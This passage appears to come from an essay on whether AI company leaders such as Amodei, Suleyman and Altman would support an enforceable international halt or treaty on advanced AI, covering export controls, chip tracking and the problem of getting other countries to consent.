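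Quartz took Amodei's essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay consistent with what Amodei had done and written before, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

Suleyman sees a similar obstacle. Companies that build less safe models may be able to move faster, so he thinks caution requires coordination among companies and governments.

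Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was looking beyond superintelligence and thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. His remarks don't suggest that he is preparing for a long halt, but they are better evidence of what he expects than of what he would do if governments proposed a treaty.

Amodei's position is easier to test, because his stated objection is that a halt can't be enforced. He already supports export controls, which work only if governments can track advanced chips. The treaty MIRI's researchers drafted depends on the same ability. But a treaty also needs the other side's consent, and Amodei doesn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop.
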